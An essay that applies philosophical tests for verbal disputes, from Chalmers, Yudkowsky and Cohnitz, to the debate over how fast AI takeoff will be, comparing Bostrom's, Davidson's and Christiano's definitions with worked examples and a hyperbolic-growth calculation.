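# Is the disagreement about AI takeoff about definitions or about predictions?

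## What is the dispute about AI takeoff, and what is a verbal dispute?

AI "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, along with the accompanying changes in the world. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, describes it as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. Researchers have argued publicly about takeoff since at least 2008. They disagree about how long it will last and how abrupt it will be, and some doubt that it will happen. They also use the word in different ways, so some of their apparent disagreement about the future may be about vocabulary.

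Takeoff runs from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, use AGI to mean AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks, and they say they have no very precise definition in mind. Other writers define AGI more strictly, which can move the start of takeoff by years.

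### The intelligence explosion

Most arguments for a rapid takeoff go back to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

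Whether it would follow depends on a quantity that Good did not know and nobody has measured since. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) calls it the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He compares this to a chain reaction in a pile of uranium bricks. A neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1, at a speed that depends on how soon the new neutrons arrive. The first human-made critical reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its neutron output every two minutes, because it relied on a small share of neutrons that came late. If the neutrons released immediately had produced the same k on their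 own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky does not claim that minds behave like uranium, but the example shows how two people could agree that AI will improve itself and still expect very different speeds.

### Four broad positions

Yudkowsky expects a sudden jump, in which AI crosses some threshold and surpasses human ability with little warning. Others expect a fast but continuous acceleration, in which AI transforms the world within years but weaker systems have large effects before stronger ones exist. Paul Christiano defends this view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), arguing that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build the worse version first. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, expected gradual change like that of the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, as the blog Astral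 Codex Ten recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Some people expect no takeoff at all, and Fisher and Severini call them "skeptics", a mixed group who share little beyond the belief that AI cannot or will not live up to such hopes and fears.

Under the name "intelligence fizzle", Yudkowsky sets out an argument that an AI could improve itself but would gain too little from doing so for a takeoff to happen. On most interesting problems in computer science, the argument goes, a linear gain in performance requires an exponential increase in computing power. An AI that invested an amount of work w in itself would then get back something like log(w). If it reinvested that return, it would reach log(w + log(w)). With w at a million and natural logarithms, that is larger than log(w) by about one part in a million.

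The labels for these positions can mislead. By Yudkowsky's account, the "gradual" change Hanson predicts ends with a world economy that doubles every month to every year, compared with about every 25 years now. Christiano, the leading defender of "slow" takeoff after Hanson, still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance when Astral Codex Ten described his views. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the same blog, describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. People had called this kind of future "slow takeoff" too, a name Davidson considers a misnomer. The post compares the forecast to the face of Mount Everest because the change is continuous but very steep.

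### Why the answer matters

If weaker AI systems transform the economy first, everyone will see that something enormous is under way. Researchers can then test AI that is slightly below human level and learn from its failures, and governments have time to act. But *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that no one is in charge in this scenario, so the outcome depends on the usual competition among states and companies. If AI instead improves in a sudden jump, there is no warning and no room for trial and error, so the theory of alignment, meaning how to make an AI pursue what its makers intend, must be ready before the AI exists. However, whoever builds that first AI controls the whole process and can do things properly without lobbying anybody. So the slower the takeoff a person expects, the more it makes sense to work on steering governments and firms, and the less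 on getting every technical detail right beforehand.

A person who expects no takeoff has little reason to do either, and governments sometimes overlook this position. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by many prominent researchers, that warned of extinction from AI. Within two weeks the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed initiatives in response. Fisher and Severini object that he presented the warning as the uniform judgement of experts, when experts were divided over whether AGI would transform society at all. They add that belief in a coming transformation gives everyone who holds it a reason to try to be the first to achieve it.

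Given these stakes, misunderstanding the word is harmful. A minister who hears "slow takeoff" and pictures forty years will plan differently from one who knows the speaker meant four years.

Fisher and Severini think the disagreement about takeoff is more philosophical than technical, and that it depends on beliefs about how technology changes over the long run. They may be right, but that would not make it a dispute about words, because two people with different beliefs about technological change can use "takeoff" in the same sense and still expect different things to happen.

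### Disputes about words and disputes about facts

The best-known example of a verbal dispute comes from *What Pragmatism Means*, a lecture in William James's *Pragmatism* (1907). On a camping trip, James returned from a walk to find his companions evenly split over whether a man goes round a squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk while the man moves quickly round the tree to catch sight of it, but the squirrel moves just as fast and always keeps the trunk between them. James replied that the answer depends on what "going round" means. If it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man goes round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left, he does not, because the squirrel's belly always faces him. The campers agreed about where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so they had nothing left to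 argue about once James distinguished the two meanings.

In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers defines a verbal dispute in terms of a sentence that one person asserts and another rejects. Their dispute is verbal when they disagree about the meaning of some expression in the sentence and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. A rough test is whether reasonable people in their position would agree about the sentence if they agreed on what the expression meant.

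Chalmers gives the contrasting example of a dispute over whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer. (A jury acquitted Simpson, a former American football star, of murdering his ex-wife.) The two parties may mean exactly the same thing by "murderer" but disagree about whether Simpson slashed his ex-wife's neck. A dispute is substantive when it remains after the parties agree on what the words mean. Chalmers cautions that although only one of the two people would include Simpson in a list of murderers, this does not show that they mean different things by the word. Similarly, two researchers who disagree about whether a system is AGI may define AGI differently, or may share a definition and disagree about what the system can do.

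A dispute can be verbal even if neither side could define the word. Chalmers quotes Ishmael in *Moby Dick*, who insists that the whale is a fish while granting that it has lungs and warm blood. Ishmael and the naturalist Linnaeus could agree on every fact about the whale's body and differ only over whether to classify animals as "fish" by appearance or by biology. Much discussion of takeoff also lacks a clear definition of the word. AI Impacts observes that the criteria for takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous, so people who disagree about takeoff will often give only a vague definition when asked for one.

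Insisting on the ordinary meaning does not help either. Some of James's companions called his answer a shuffling evasion and said that they meant plain English "round". Chalmers argues that the quarrel would still be verbal even if both sides intended the word in whatever sense their community gives it, and the community had only one sense. One side would then be wrong about English, and that mistake would be producing the quarrel.

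Many real disputes are what Chalmers calls partly verbal, because they come partly from a difference over meaning and partly from a difference over the facts. For example, an engineer might use "slow takeoff" to mean a takeoff without jumps, while an economist uses it to mean one that lasts decades. The engineer says that takeoff will be slow, and the economist denies it. Clarifying the term would resolve part of their dispute. But if the economist also expects a sudden jump, they would still disagree about whether one will happen, whatever words they use.

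Agreement can also be verbal. Suppose the economist expects takeoff to last forty years, and the engineer expects a smooth takeoff lasting four. Both will say takeoff will be slow, but only because the economist uses "slow" to mean long and the engineer uses it to mean smooth. They should be preparing for different futures. Verbal agreement is harder to catch than a verbal dispute, since people who seem to agree rarely ask each other what they mean.

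Whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is arguing and what they already agree about. James's campers agreed about all the movements, so their dispute over "the man goes round the squirrel" was verbal. Chalmers imagines other people who agree that the man went round some animal but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, so their dispute over the same sentence is factual. He says that the argument over whether free will is compatible with determinism may likewise be verbal between one pair of philosophers and substantive between another. The question of whether the disagreement about takeoff is verbal therefore has no single answer and has to be asked about particular people at a particular time.

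A verbal dispute can still matter. Chalmers notes that when a contract or a law contains the disputed word, what the word covers can have serious consequences. That would be true of a contract that uses the term "AGI". If the aim is to know what will happen to the world, though, James's question is the right one: what practical difference would it make if one side were right and the other wrong?

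### One sentence, disputed twice

Suppose two researchers, Ruth and Peter, are arguing about AI takeoff. Ruth says it will be slow, and Peter says it won't. Someone listening to them could not tell whether they disagreed about definitions or about predictions.

Suppose first that a colleague gets Ruth and Peter to write down what they expect, year by year, without using the word "takeoff" or any substitute for it. (This is much like Chalmers's method of elimination.) Their lists are the same. AI reaches the level of a good human researcher in 2030 and improves every few months, without a leap, until it is far beyond anyone in 2037. Hospitals, ministries and most firms adopt it late, so world output grows by about 3 percent a year through 2036 and then doubles in 2037. Ruth said "slow" because the climb in ability takes seven years. Peter said "fast" because the economy goes almost directly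 from ordinary growth to doubling in one year. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes roughly this kind of future, in which takeoff is slow by technological progress and fast by GDP. Ruth and Peter can both accept that description without changing any of their dates.

Now suppose the colleague asks what they mean by "slow", and both answer that AI speeds up the world economy for several years before output first doubles within a single year. This time their lists of predictions differ. Ruth expects AI well short of AGI to push world growth to 10 percent by 2033 and 20 percent by 2035. Peter expects growth of 3 percent every year until one laboratory's system begins to improve itself, and he doubts that anyone will publish growth figures after that. Ruth would advise a government to watch the early effects and adjust its rules as it learns. Peter would advise it to have every protection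 in place beforehand, because he expects 2035 to look much like 2032. They already agree on what "slow" means, so growth of 3 percent in 2035 would show that Ruth was wrong about the economy.

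## How can one test whether a dispute is only about a word?

The colleague who questioned Ruth and Peter had an easy job because both could say exactly what they meant by "slow". Most people who argue about takeoff cannot do this, and even their honest definitions can mislead someone trying to find out whether they are arguing only about a word.

In *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, Daniel Cohnitz (2020) imagines two people who are wrong about how they themselves use "bachelor". One believes he has always used it for all men, and the other believes she has always used it for all unmarried people. Their definitions conflict, but both apply the word only to unmarried men, and they can discover this by trying it on particular cases. Comparing only their definitions would suggest a difference in meaning that does not exist.

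People can also talk past each other when their definitions match. Cohnitz quotes an example from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson. An American says that more than seven billion people live on earth, and Guido, a native German speaker, says there are far fewer. They agree about how many people there are, but Guido has confused the English "billion" (a thousand million) with the German "Billion" (a million million). Both would still say that they meant "billion" in the ordinary English sense, because Guido is speaking English and wants to use the word as English speakers do.

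Cases like Guido's explain why Chalmers's test for verbal disputes does not use definitions. A common proposal is that a dispute is verbal when the two sides' definitions turn the disputed sentence into two different statements, and the sides agree about which of those statements are true. Chalmers accepts this as a good sign of a verbal dispute, but the proposal misses disputes over words that nobody can define, such as Ishmael's "fish", and disputes like Guido's, in which both sides defer to the same community and so mean the same thing by the word.

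### The method of elimination

Chalmers published this test, the method of elimination, in 2011. It starts with a sentence *S* that one person asserts and another rejects, and a word *T* in that sentence that may be causing the dispute. The parties stop using *T* and look for a sentence *S′* without it that they still disagree about. The disagreement over *S′* must not itself be verbal, and it must have been part of the original dispute. If they find such a sentence, the dispute over *S* was not wholly verbal, or at least there is a closely related dispute that is real. If there is no such sentence, the dispute was wholly verbal, except in the rare case where the language has no other words for stating the disagreement.

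The two people who disagree about Simpson can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck. Two astronomers arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to disagree about once they stop using the word "planet". *S′* doesn't have to mean the same as *S*, but it does have to capture some of what the dispute was about. "He slashed her neck" does this for the Simpson dispute, even though it doesn't define "he is a murderer".

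The requirement that *S′* was part of the original dispute keeps the test from being too easy, since any two people disagree about something. According to Chalmers, the disagreement over *S′* is part of the dispute over *S* if agreeing that *S′* is true would lead reasonable parties to agree that *S* is true, and agreeing that *S′* is false would lead them to agree that *S* is false. The astronomers may also disagree about whether Mars ever had life, but settling that would not bring them any closer to agreement about Pluto.

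Chalmers excludes any sentence that passes both questions but bears on the dispute only through a question about the word. Suppose the astronomers disagree about whether scientists should respect tradition. Settling that might also settle whether Pluto is a planet, but only by settling how to use the word "planet".

The two questions are a rough guide. They sometimes identify a real disagreement that merely accompanies a wholly verbal one, because agreeing about *S′* would change one person's mind about much else. Chalmers thinks this does little harm, since the parties end up discussing something real. He does not offer the method as a definition of a verbal dispute, which would be circular because anyone who uses the method must already be able to recognise a non-verbal disagreement over *S′*. The method helps by replacing an unclear case with a clearer one.

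If the dispute over *S′* might also be only about a word, the parties can repeat the test on the words in *S′*. Chalmers does this with the argument about free will and determinism. Without the term "free will", two philosophers might still disagree about whether determinism rules out moral responsibility, and they could then try giving up the term "moral responsibility" too. Or they might agree that determinism allows a limited degree of responsibility but not the higher degree that would justify punishing people because they deserve it. In that case they were only arguing about which degree the term "free will" requires.

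### Numbering the meanings

For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers recommends a shortcut he calls the subscript gambit. Suppose one person says freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They stop using "freedom" and call the first ability freedom₁ and the second freedom₂. Then they look for a disagreement about freedom₁ or freedom₂ that would at least partly settle the original question if they resolved it. For example, they may disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂. If they agree about what each ability is worth and what follows from having it, their dispute was probably verbal.

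People often respond by asking which of the two is *really* freedom. Chalmers replies that once the parties agree about everything else, this can only be a question about how people use the word or think of the concept. He imagines a prize for correctly answering whether the man goes round the squirrel. The answer would then be worth money, but people would find it by studying how English speakers use "go round". A dispute about the exact position of a particle is normally just as pointless, but it would matter if the path of an asteroid heading for the earth depended on that particle. Studying English would not settle that dispute.

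Chalmers would replace the question "What is X?" with the questions of what we want X for and what could serve that purpose. Two people who ask whether a system is AGI may need to know different things, because one has a contract that depends on the answer and the other wants to know whether AI research is about to speed up.

### Yudkowsky's taboo

Yudkowsky had already proposed a similar technique in his 2008 essay *Taboo Your Words*. He took the name from the party game Taboo, in which a player gets a partner to guess a word without saying it or any of five related words. A player with the card "baseball" cannot say "sport", "bat", "hit", "pitch" or "base". He suggests that people in an argument ban a troublesome word in the same way, along with its synonyms.

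In his main example, Albert says a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it does not. Without the word "sound", Albert has to say the tree produces acoustic vibrations and Barry has to say it produces no auditory experiences, and both statements can be true. But the technique can also uncover a disagreement. Suppose Albert and Barry both call Socrates "human", but only Albert's idea of a human includes dying after drinking hemlock. They expect different things to happen when Socrates drinks it, but may not notice because they use the same word.

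Yudkowsky thought that talk about AI concealed disagreements of this kind. He guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would say yes if asked whether we would have artificial intelligence in thirty years, and would congratulate themselves on their consensus. But if they had to describe what they expected to see without words like "computers" or "think", they might turn out to expect very different things. He had not polled anyone, but his example shows why the technique is worth using even on people who seem to agree.

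The technique is stricter than asking for a definition, because a definition can swap one vague word for another. Yudkowsky tells people to describe "outward observables and interior mechanisms" without inventing a new term. In *Replace the Symbol with the Substance*, he describes a baseball bat as a long, round, tapering wooden rod, narrow enough at one end for a person to grip and swing. People rarely do this, probably partly because it takes more effort than saying "bat".

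Another reason is pride. In *Disputing Definitions*, Albert and Barry move from talking about the forest to insulting each other and then consulting a dictionary, which lists both meanings. By then neither can back down without losing face, although they agree about virtually everything that happens in the forest. Yudkowsky then imagines a time traveller who asks them, before the argument starts, how they want to define "sound". Albert says that any definition will do if people use it consistently, and Barry suggests flipping a coin. The time traveller proposes that each use a new word for what he means, "alberzle" for Albert and "bargulum" for Barry. Like Chalmers's subscripts, these words keep the two meanings separate. Yudkowsky warns about new terms, but these are safe because Albert and Barry have already said what each one stands for.

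### Any disagreement, or a difference in what people expect to see?

Once the disputed word is removed, Chalmers looks for any remaining disagreement that was part of the original dispute, while Yudkowsky looks for a difference in what the parties expect to experience. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, from 2007, Yudkowsky notes that two people arguing about the tree would expect to find it lying in the same direction, to hear the same things on a recorder left beside it, and to see the same traces from a device measuring anyone's brain activity. He concludes that people who cannot find a difference of this kind are probably arguing about labels, or about beliefs that have no connection to experience. He adds that it is even better to ask what a belief rules out, because a belief that allows anything to happen predicts nothing.

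The two standards usually give the same result, but not always. Chalmers mentions a dispute about whether the number of odd digits in the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits of pi is odd or even. No computer could ever write out that many digits, so the two people may never see anything that shows who is right. They still disagree, and distinguishing two senses of "odd" would not resolve the disagreement. People can also anticipate different things even when their dispute is only about a word. Albert and Barry might expect to find the tree lying in different directions, but that has nothing to do with whether it made a sound. Chalmers excludes such differences by requiring that *S′* was part of the dispute. Yudkowsky makes the same point more loosely when he advises people to keep track of some testable proposition that the argument is about.

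Yudkowsky accepts that beliefs about unseen things can be meaningful. Nobody sees the atoms in a brick, he says, but they are there. His example of a useful belief of this kind is the strength of gravity. Someone who knows that, and knows that a building is about 120 metres tall, can predict that a bowling ball dropped from the roof will hit the ground after five seconds. So a theory about why AI will improve quickly or slowly is meaningful if it leads to an expectation about what people will see.

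### "Takeoff will be slow" without the words

Suppose Ruth and Peter start their argument again, and this time nobody knows what either of them means. Ruth says takeoff will be slow, and Peter says it won't. Their colleague bans "takeoff", "slow" and "AGI", along with words they might use instead, such as "explosion", "singularity", "gradual", "sudden", "fast", "human-level" and "superintelligence".

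Ruth tries "machines will overtake us step by step", and Peter tries "one day a system will leave everyone behind". The colleague rejects both, because "step by step" means "gradual" and she can't tell from "overtake" or "leave behind" what anyone would see. She asks them to describe events and put dates on them.

Ruth says that in 2030 a laboratory will have software that can do all the work of its researchers, and that another seven years will pass before any software can do in a day what would take the best human research team a year. Peter says the gap between those two milestones will be only one year. They now seem to disagree by six years.

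But Ruth and Peter may mean different things by "can do all the work", so the colleague repeats the test on that phrase by asking what each of them would check. Ruth would give the software every test that the laboratory has for its researchers. Peter would send the researchers home for three months and see whether the software improved as quickly as before. The colleague writes down all three events and asks both of them when they expect each one to happen.

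| Event | Ruth expects it in | Peter expects it in |
|---|---|---|
| Software passes every test the laboratory has for its researchers | 2030 | 2030 |
| The laboratory sends its researchers home for three months and its software improves as quickly as before | 2034 | 2033 |
| Software does in a day what would take the best human team a year | 2037 | 2034 |

Ruth counted from the tests and Peter from the empty laboratory. If both count from the tests, Ruth expects seven years and Peter four. If both count from the empty laboratory, Ruth expects three years and Peter one. So three or four of the six years between their original estimates came from reading "can do all the work" differently.

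The rest of the disagreement is real if the colleague can find a suitable *S′*. She tries three sentences:

- "Most large firms will cut their office staff before 2030." Ruth accepts this and Peter rejects it. But Peter says that even if it were true he would not call takeoff slow, because he was talking about what happens inside laboratories. The disagreement is real, but it was not part of this dispute.
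- "Researchers should use 'takeoff' only for changes in the economy." They disagree about this too, and settling it might change what they say about *S*. But it would do so only by changing how they use the word, so Chalmers's rule excludes it.
- "Before 2036, no software will do in a day what would take the best human team a year." Ruth accepts this and Peter rejects it. Peter says that if it is true he will agree that takeoff was slow, and Ruth says that if it is false she will agree that it was not.

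The last sentence is the *S′* they were looking for, because it contains none of the banned words and they both understand it the same way. Their dispute was therefore partly verbal.

The sentence also meets Yudkowsky's standard, because Ruth and Peter expect to see different things in 2035. Since that is a long time to wait, the colleague asks why they expect different dates. Ruth says that better software requires large experiments, which need more chips and therefore new factories. Peter thinks the software will get much more out of the chips the laboratory already has. Their answers give them something to check sooner. If a laboratory's software improves greatly between 2030 and 2032 while its supply of chips stays the same, Ruth will have a reason to doubt her date. If the software barely improves, Peter will have a reason to doubt his.

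Ruth and Peter can then go back to using the word "takeoff". If they call the time since the tests takeoff₁ and the time since the empty laboratory takeoff₂, it will be clear that Peter's one year doesn't contradict Ruth's seven.

### When the words run out

The method assumes that people can restate their disagreement in other words. Chalmers imagines a language whose only predicate is "tall". If its speakers banned the word, they could not state a disagreement about somebody's height, but they might still have one. He calls this vocabulary exhaustion.

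English has far more words, but it can also run out of ways to restate a dispute. Suppose a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, disagree about whether an act is right. If they can't use "right", they can still disagree about whether people ought to do it. If they also can't use "ought" or any other moral word, they may agree about every fact they can still state. Something similar can happen when two people disagree about whether mice are conscious, because "mice have experiences" only restates the question. Chalmers calls these bedrock disputes, meaning real rather than verbal disputes about a concept so basic that nothing simpler can explain what is at issue. His tentative list of such concepts includes consciousness, some kinds of "ought", existence, and perhaps explanation.

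Someone who is losing an argument could claim that the disputed concept is bedrock. Chalmers admits that he has no foolproof way to decide which concepts qualify, but he thinks people can rarely make this claim plausibly. If two people agree about every other fact concerning an object and still disagree about whether it is a car, they are arguing about the word "car". "Takeoff" is similar, because two people who agreed about what every AI system could do, when it could do it, and how the economy changed would have no further fact to disagree about. The separate dispute about whether anyone *ought* to build such systems could reach bedrock.

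Cohnitz thinks the idea of bedrock makes it too easy for philosophers to count their disputes as substantive, because those disputes are usually about fundamental concepts. In an example he takes from Chalmers, humans and Martians look at a table with two apples on it. The humans say there are two objects, and the Martians say there are three, because they count the pair of apples as a further object. Chalmers suggests that they could agree that the table holds two "h-objects" and three "m-objects". Cohnitz replies that this might not end the argument. The humans might insist that m-objects don't really exist, and the Martians might insist that they do, because each side has its own primitive concept of existence and cannot acquire the other's. Chalmers's method would then class the dispute as substantive, but Cohnitz thinks the two sides are still talking past each other. He calls this a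 deep conceptual disagreement.

So a disagreement that survives every new distinction might still come from a difference in concepts. Cohnitz accepts that the tests described here cannot show when this has happened, and says that people who suspect it will need independent evidence. This limit is serious for disputes about existence. It matters less for takeoff, because a deep disagreement in Cohnitz's sense requires people who *cannot* learn the relevant distinction, and Ruth learned what Peter meant in one conversation. Even if one person thinks of intelligence as a single quantity and another denies that there is any such thing, they can both ask whether an AI that improves at mathematics also improves at persuading people or running a business, and they can answer that without using the word "intelligence".

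### Disagreements that nobody can check

Some disagreements about takeoff resemble the one about the digits of pi. Suppose two researchers agree about everything that has happened by 2040, but disagree about whether a ban on chip sales in 2027 would have delayed takeoff. Nobody can go back and impose the ban to find out. Yet they would still disagree however they clarified "delayed", so their dispute is not about labels, though a strict reader of Yudkowsky might say it is.

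This is a reason to use Chalmers's standard when the question is whether people disagree at all. But people who disagree about what would have happened usually also make different predictions. Someone who thinks a ban would have worked in 2027 will probably also expect the next ban to work, which can be checked if one is imposed. If the two researchers expected the same results from every future ban, they would still disagree about 2027, but nobody would need to know who was right to decide what to do next.

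A more practical problem is that the difference may become visible too late. Two people can make the same predictions about the next ten years but very different ones about the eleventh. If one of them is right that the eleventh year will leave no time to respond, waiting for the evidence is useless. They can sometimes find an earlier test by asking about mechanisms, as Ruth and Peter did with the chips, but there may not be one.

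### Arguing about how people should use a word

Sometimes people know they are using a word differently but keep arguing because they care how everyone else will use it. The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell call this metalinguistic negotiation. On their account, two people can mean different things by a word and still genuinely disagree, because each is recommending a way to use it.

Chalmers discusses the same kind of argument as "the ethics of terminology", a phrase he takes from the philosopher C. S. Peirce. He thinks the astronomers' dispute about Pluto is best understood this way, as a dispute about whether "planet" should include it, given the word's role in science and the wider culture. Such a choice can have much larger consequences. If a community counts some treatment of prisoners as "torture", people's attitudes towards it may change greatly, even if nobody has learned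 anything new about it.

The method of elimination seems to have a problem when a law depends on the disputed word. Suppose a law requires the government to inspect any company that builds AGI. Two officials agree about everything a new system can do, but one says it is AGI and the other says it is not. Without the word "AGI" they have no disagreement left about the system, and Chalmers's rule excludes disagreements about how to use the word. So the method classes the dispute as wholly verbal. But if someone then told the officials that they had nothing to argue about, the company might escape inspection.

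But the method correctly answers the officials' question, which was about the system. They can now ask a separate question without using the word, which is whether the government should inspect companies that build systems with these abilities. They may have a real disagreement about that. Chalmers himself says that questions about what a word ought to mean are substantive, even though the answers may depend on people's purposes and values.

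Yudkowsky's invented words offer a simple way to recognise such cases. Albert and Barry can end their quarrel by switching to "alberzle" and "bargulum", and they lose nothing by it. The officials would lose something by switching, because the law uses the word "AGI", and whoever gives up that word also gives up the inspection or exemption attached to it. When someone refuses to replace a word with a clear substitute, it makes sense to ask what they expect to lose.

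Davidson's complaint that "slow takeoff" is a misnomer for his forecast is also about how to use words, because it changes none of the dates he predicts. Someone could dispute it without questioning his model, but would have to look at what listeners expect when they hear "slow".

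## What do researchers mean by slow and fast takeoff?

Ruth and Peter disagreed partly because they started counting years from different events. Published definitions of takeoff speed also differ in their starting points, and some do not count years at all. Those definitions are based instead on the growth of the world economy, whether one project gets far ahead of all others, or whether progress jumps above its earlier trend.

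### Clock time from human-level AI to superintelligence

One of the best-known definitions comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He measures takeoff as the time between AI that roughly matches a human and AI whose intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. According to AI Impacts' summary of his scale, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

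People often call a fast takeoff "hard" and a slow one "soft". *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) describes a hard takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days. It stresses that speed here means how fast the AI systems' intelligence changes, regardless of what people notice around them. Likewise, by Bostrom's measure, a takeoff would be fast if a machine became superintelligent in an afternoon, even if nothing changed outside the laboratory.

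Critics object to both ends of this measure. AI will probably overtake people at some skills long before others, so there may be no single date when it becomes "human-level". "Superintelligence" is also ambiguous, because Bostrom sometimes uses it for AI that greatly exceeds individual humans in nearly every field, a lower standard than exceeding all of humanity combined. A government might also care less about either point than about when AI can do an engineer's job, or when an AI's owner could overpower every rival.

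The choice of end point can change a forecast a lot. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey of AI researchers on what would happen after human-level machine intelligence. For the first two years, the median estimates were a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically and a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions. For the first thirty years, the medians were 80 and 60 percent. A journalist could report the numbers for either outcome as the experts' view of fast takeoff.

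### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

Bostrom measures takeoff from the arrival of human-level AI, while Tom Davidson measures the period leading up to it. In a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson measures the years between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He thinks people disagree more about this period than about what follows it.

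He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that a human brain does, so when a plumber looks at a pipe and decides what is wrong, that counts. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the changes needed to use AI for the task, and could make those changes within a year if they prioritised them. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the task.

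Davidson admits that 20 percent is a fairly arbitrary starting point. A few isolated successes, such as automated driving, might get AI to 5 percent, and at 50 percent AI might already be transforming the world. He estimates that at 20 percent, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output of about $100 trillion if firms used it wherever it was profitable. He considered using economic growth instead, such as the time annual growth takes to rise from 5 to 30 percent. That would be easier to measure, but AI's abilities could grow explosively while bottlenecks delayed the effect on the economy.

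Davidson's calculation starts from how much more "effective compute" (the computation used to train an AI, adjusted for software quality) the second kind of AI requires. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four factors of ten. If human investment alone raises effective compute by half a factor of ten per year, closing the gap would take eight years. But AI would be helping with the research by then, which would shorten that time. When he simulated this with many assumptions, the median was about three years.

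Three years is also his personal best guess, though he gives a 10 percent chance to less than about four months and another 10 percent to more than twenty years. If he counts only the tasks involved in software and hardware research, his best guess rises to five years. The increase doesn't mean he expects slower progress, because AI may reach the 20 percent mark earlier in research than in the wider economy, which would start the measured period sooner. If he counts from the 100 percent mark to superintelligence, his best guess is less than a year. He can therefore truthfully say that takeoff will take five years, three years or less than one without changing his beliefs about the future.

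### Two doublings of world output

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* defines takeoff speed by the growth of world output. Takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expects the same pattern at other lengths, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. Takeoff is fast if output doubles in a single year without the earlier four-year doubling. If output never doubles in a single year, takeoff is neither slow nor fast, and some people call that "no takeoff".

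People can read "before" here in two ways. The four-year doubling might have to end before the one-year doubling *begins*, or only before it *ends*. AI Impacts reads it the first way, as does the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. Christiano's looser version in *Arguments about fast takeoff* allows either reading: the economy doubles "over some 4 year interval before it doubles over any 1 year interval".

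The difference matters even for a perfectly smooth path. Suppose world output is

Y = C/(T − t)^a

where t is the date, C sets the scale, a is a positive number, and T is the date at which the formula would make output infinite. This is hyperbolic growth. The growth rate is a/(T − t), so it keeps rising as T approaches. No real economy could follow the formula all the way to T, but it can describe the years before. *Hyperbolic takeoff*, which applies a model of this kind to the debate, notes that people have long used such models to forecast a technological "singularity".

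Output doubles each time the number of years left until T shrinks by a factor of r = 2^(1/a). A doubling that begins s years before T therefore ends s/r years before T. For it to last n years, it must begin nr/(r − 1) years before T and end n/(r − 1) years before T. This gives the three moments that matter:

- The four-year doubling ends 4/(r − 1) years before T.
- The one-year doubling begins r/(r − 1) years before T.
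- The one-year doubling ends 1/(r − 1) years before T.

On the strict reading, the four-year doubling must end by the time the one-year doubling begins. This requires 4 to be at least r, so a must be at least 1/2. The loose reading requires only that 4 be greater than 1, so every path of this kind passes.

The following paths all have growth of about 3 percent in 2026 and reach T at the start of the year shown.

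| a | T | Four-year doubling | One-year doubling | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2060 | January 2052 to January 2056 | January 2058 to January 2059 | Slow | Slow |
| 1/2 | 2043 | September 2037 to September 2041 | September 2041 to September 2042 | Slow, but only just | Slow |
| 1/3 | 2037 | June 2032 to June 2036 | November 2035 to November 2036 | Fast | Slow |

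Two economists could agree on every figure in the last row and use the same definition from Christiano, but still disagree about whether takeoff was slow because they interpret the word "before" differently. Their dispute would be verbal in Chalmers's sense.

Christiano probably meant the strict reading, because on the loose one almost nothing counts as fast. Suppose output grows by 3 percent a year until one day a machine multiplies it within hours. Output is double its level of four years earlier once it has risen by about 78 percent that day, but it has to rise by about 94 percent to be double its level of one year earlier. The four-year doubling therefore finishes first, perhaps by a few minutes, so on the loose reading this extremely abrupt takeoff counts as slow.

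If growth is 3 percent now and follows the formula, a can be at least 1/2 only if T is at least about 17 years away. So under the strict reading, someone who expects hyperbolic growth to reach T within ten years should call takeoff fast, even though the path has no jumps.

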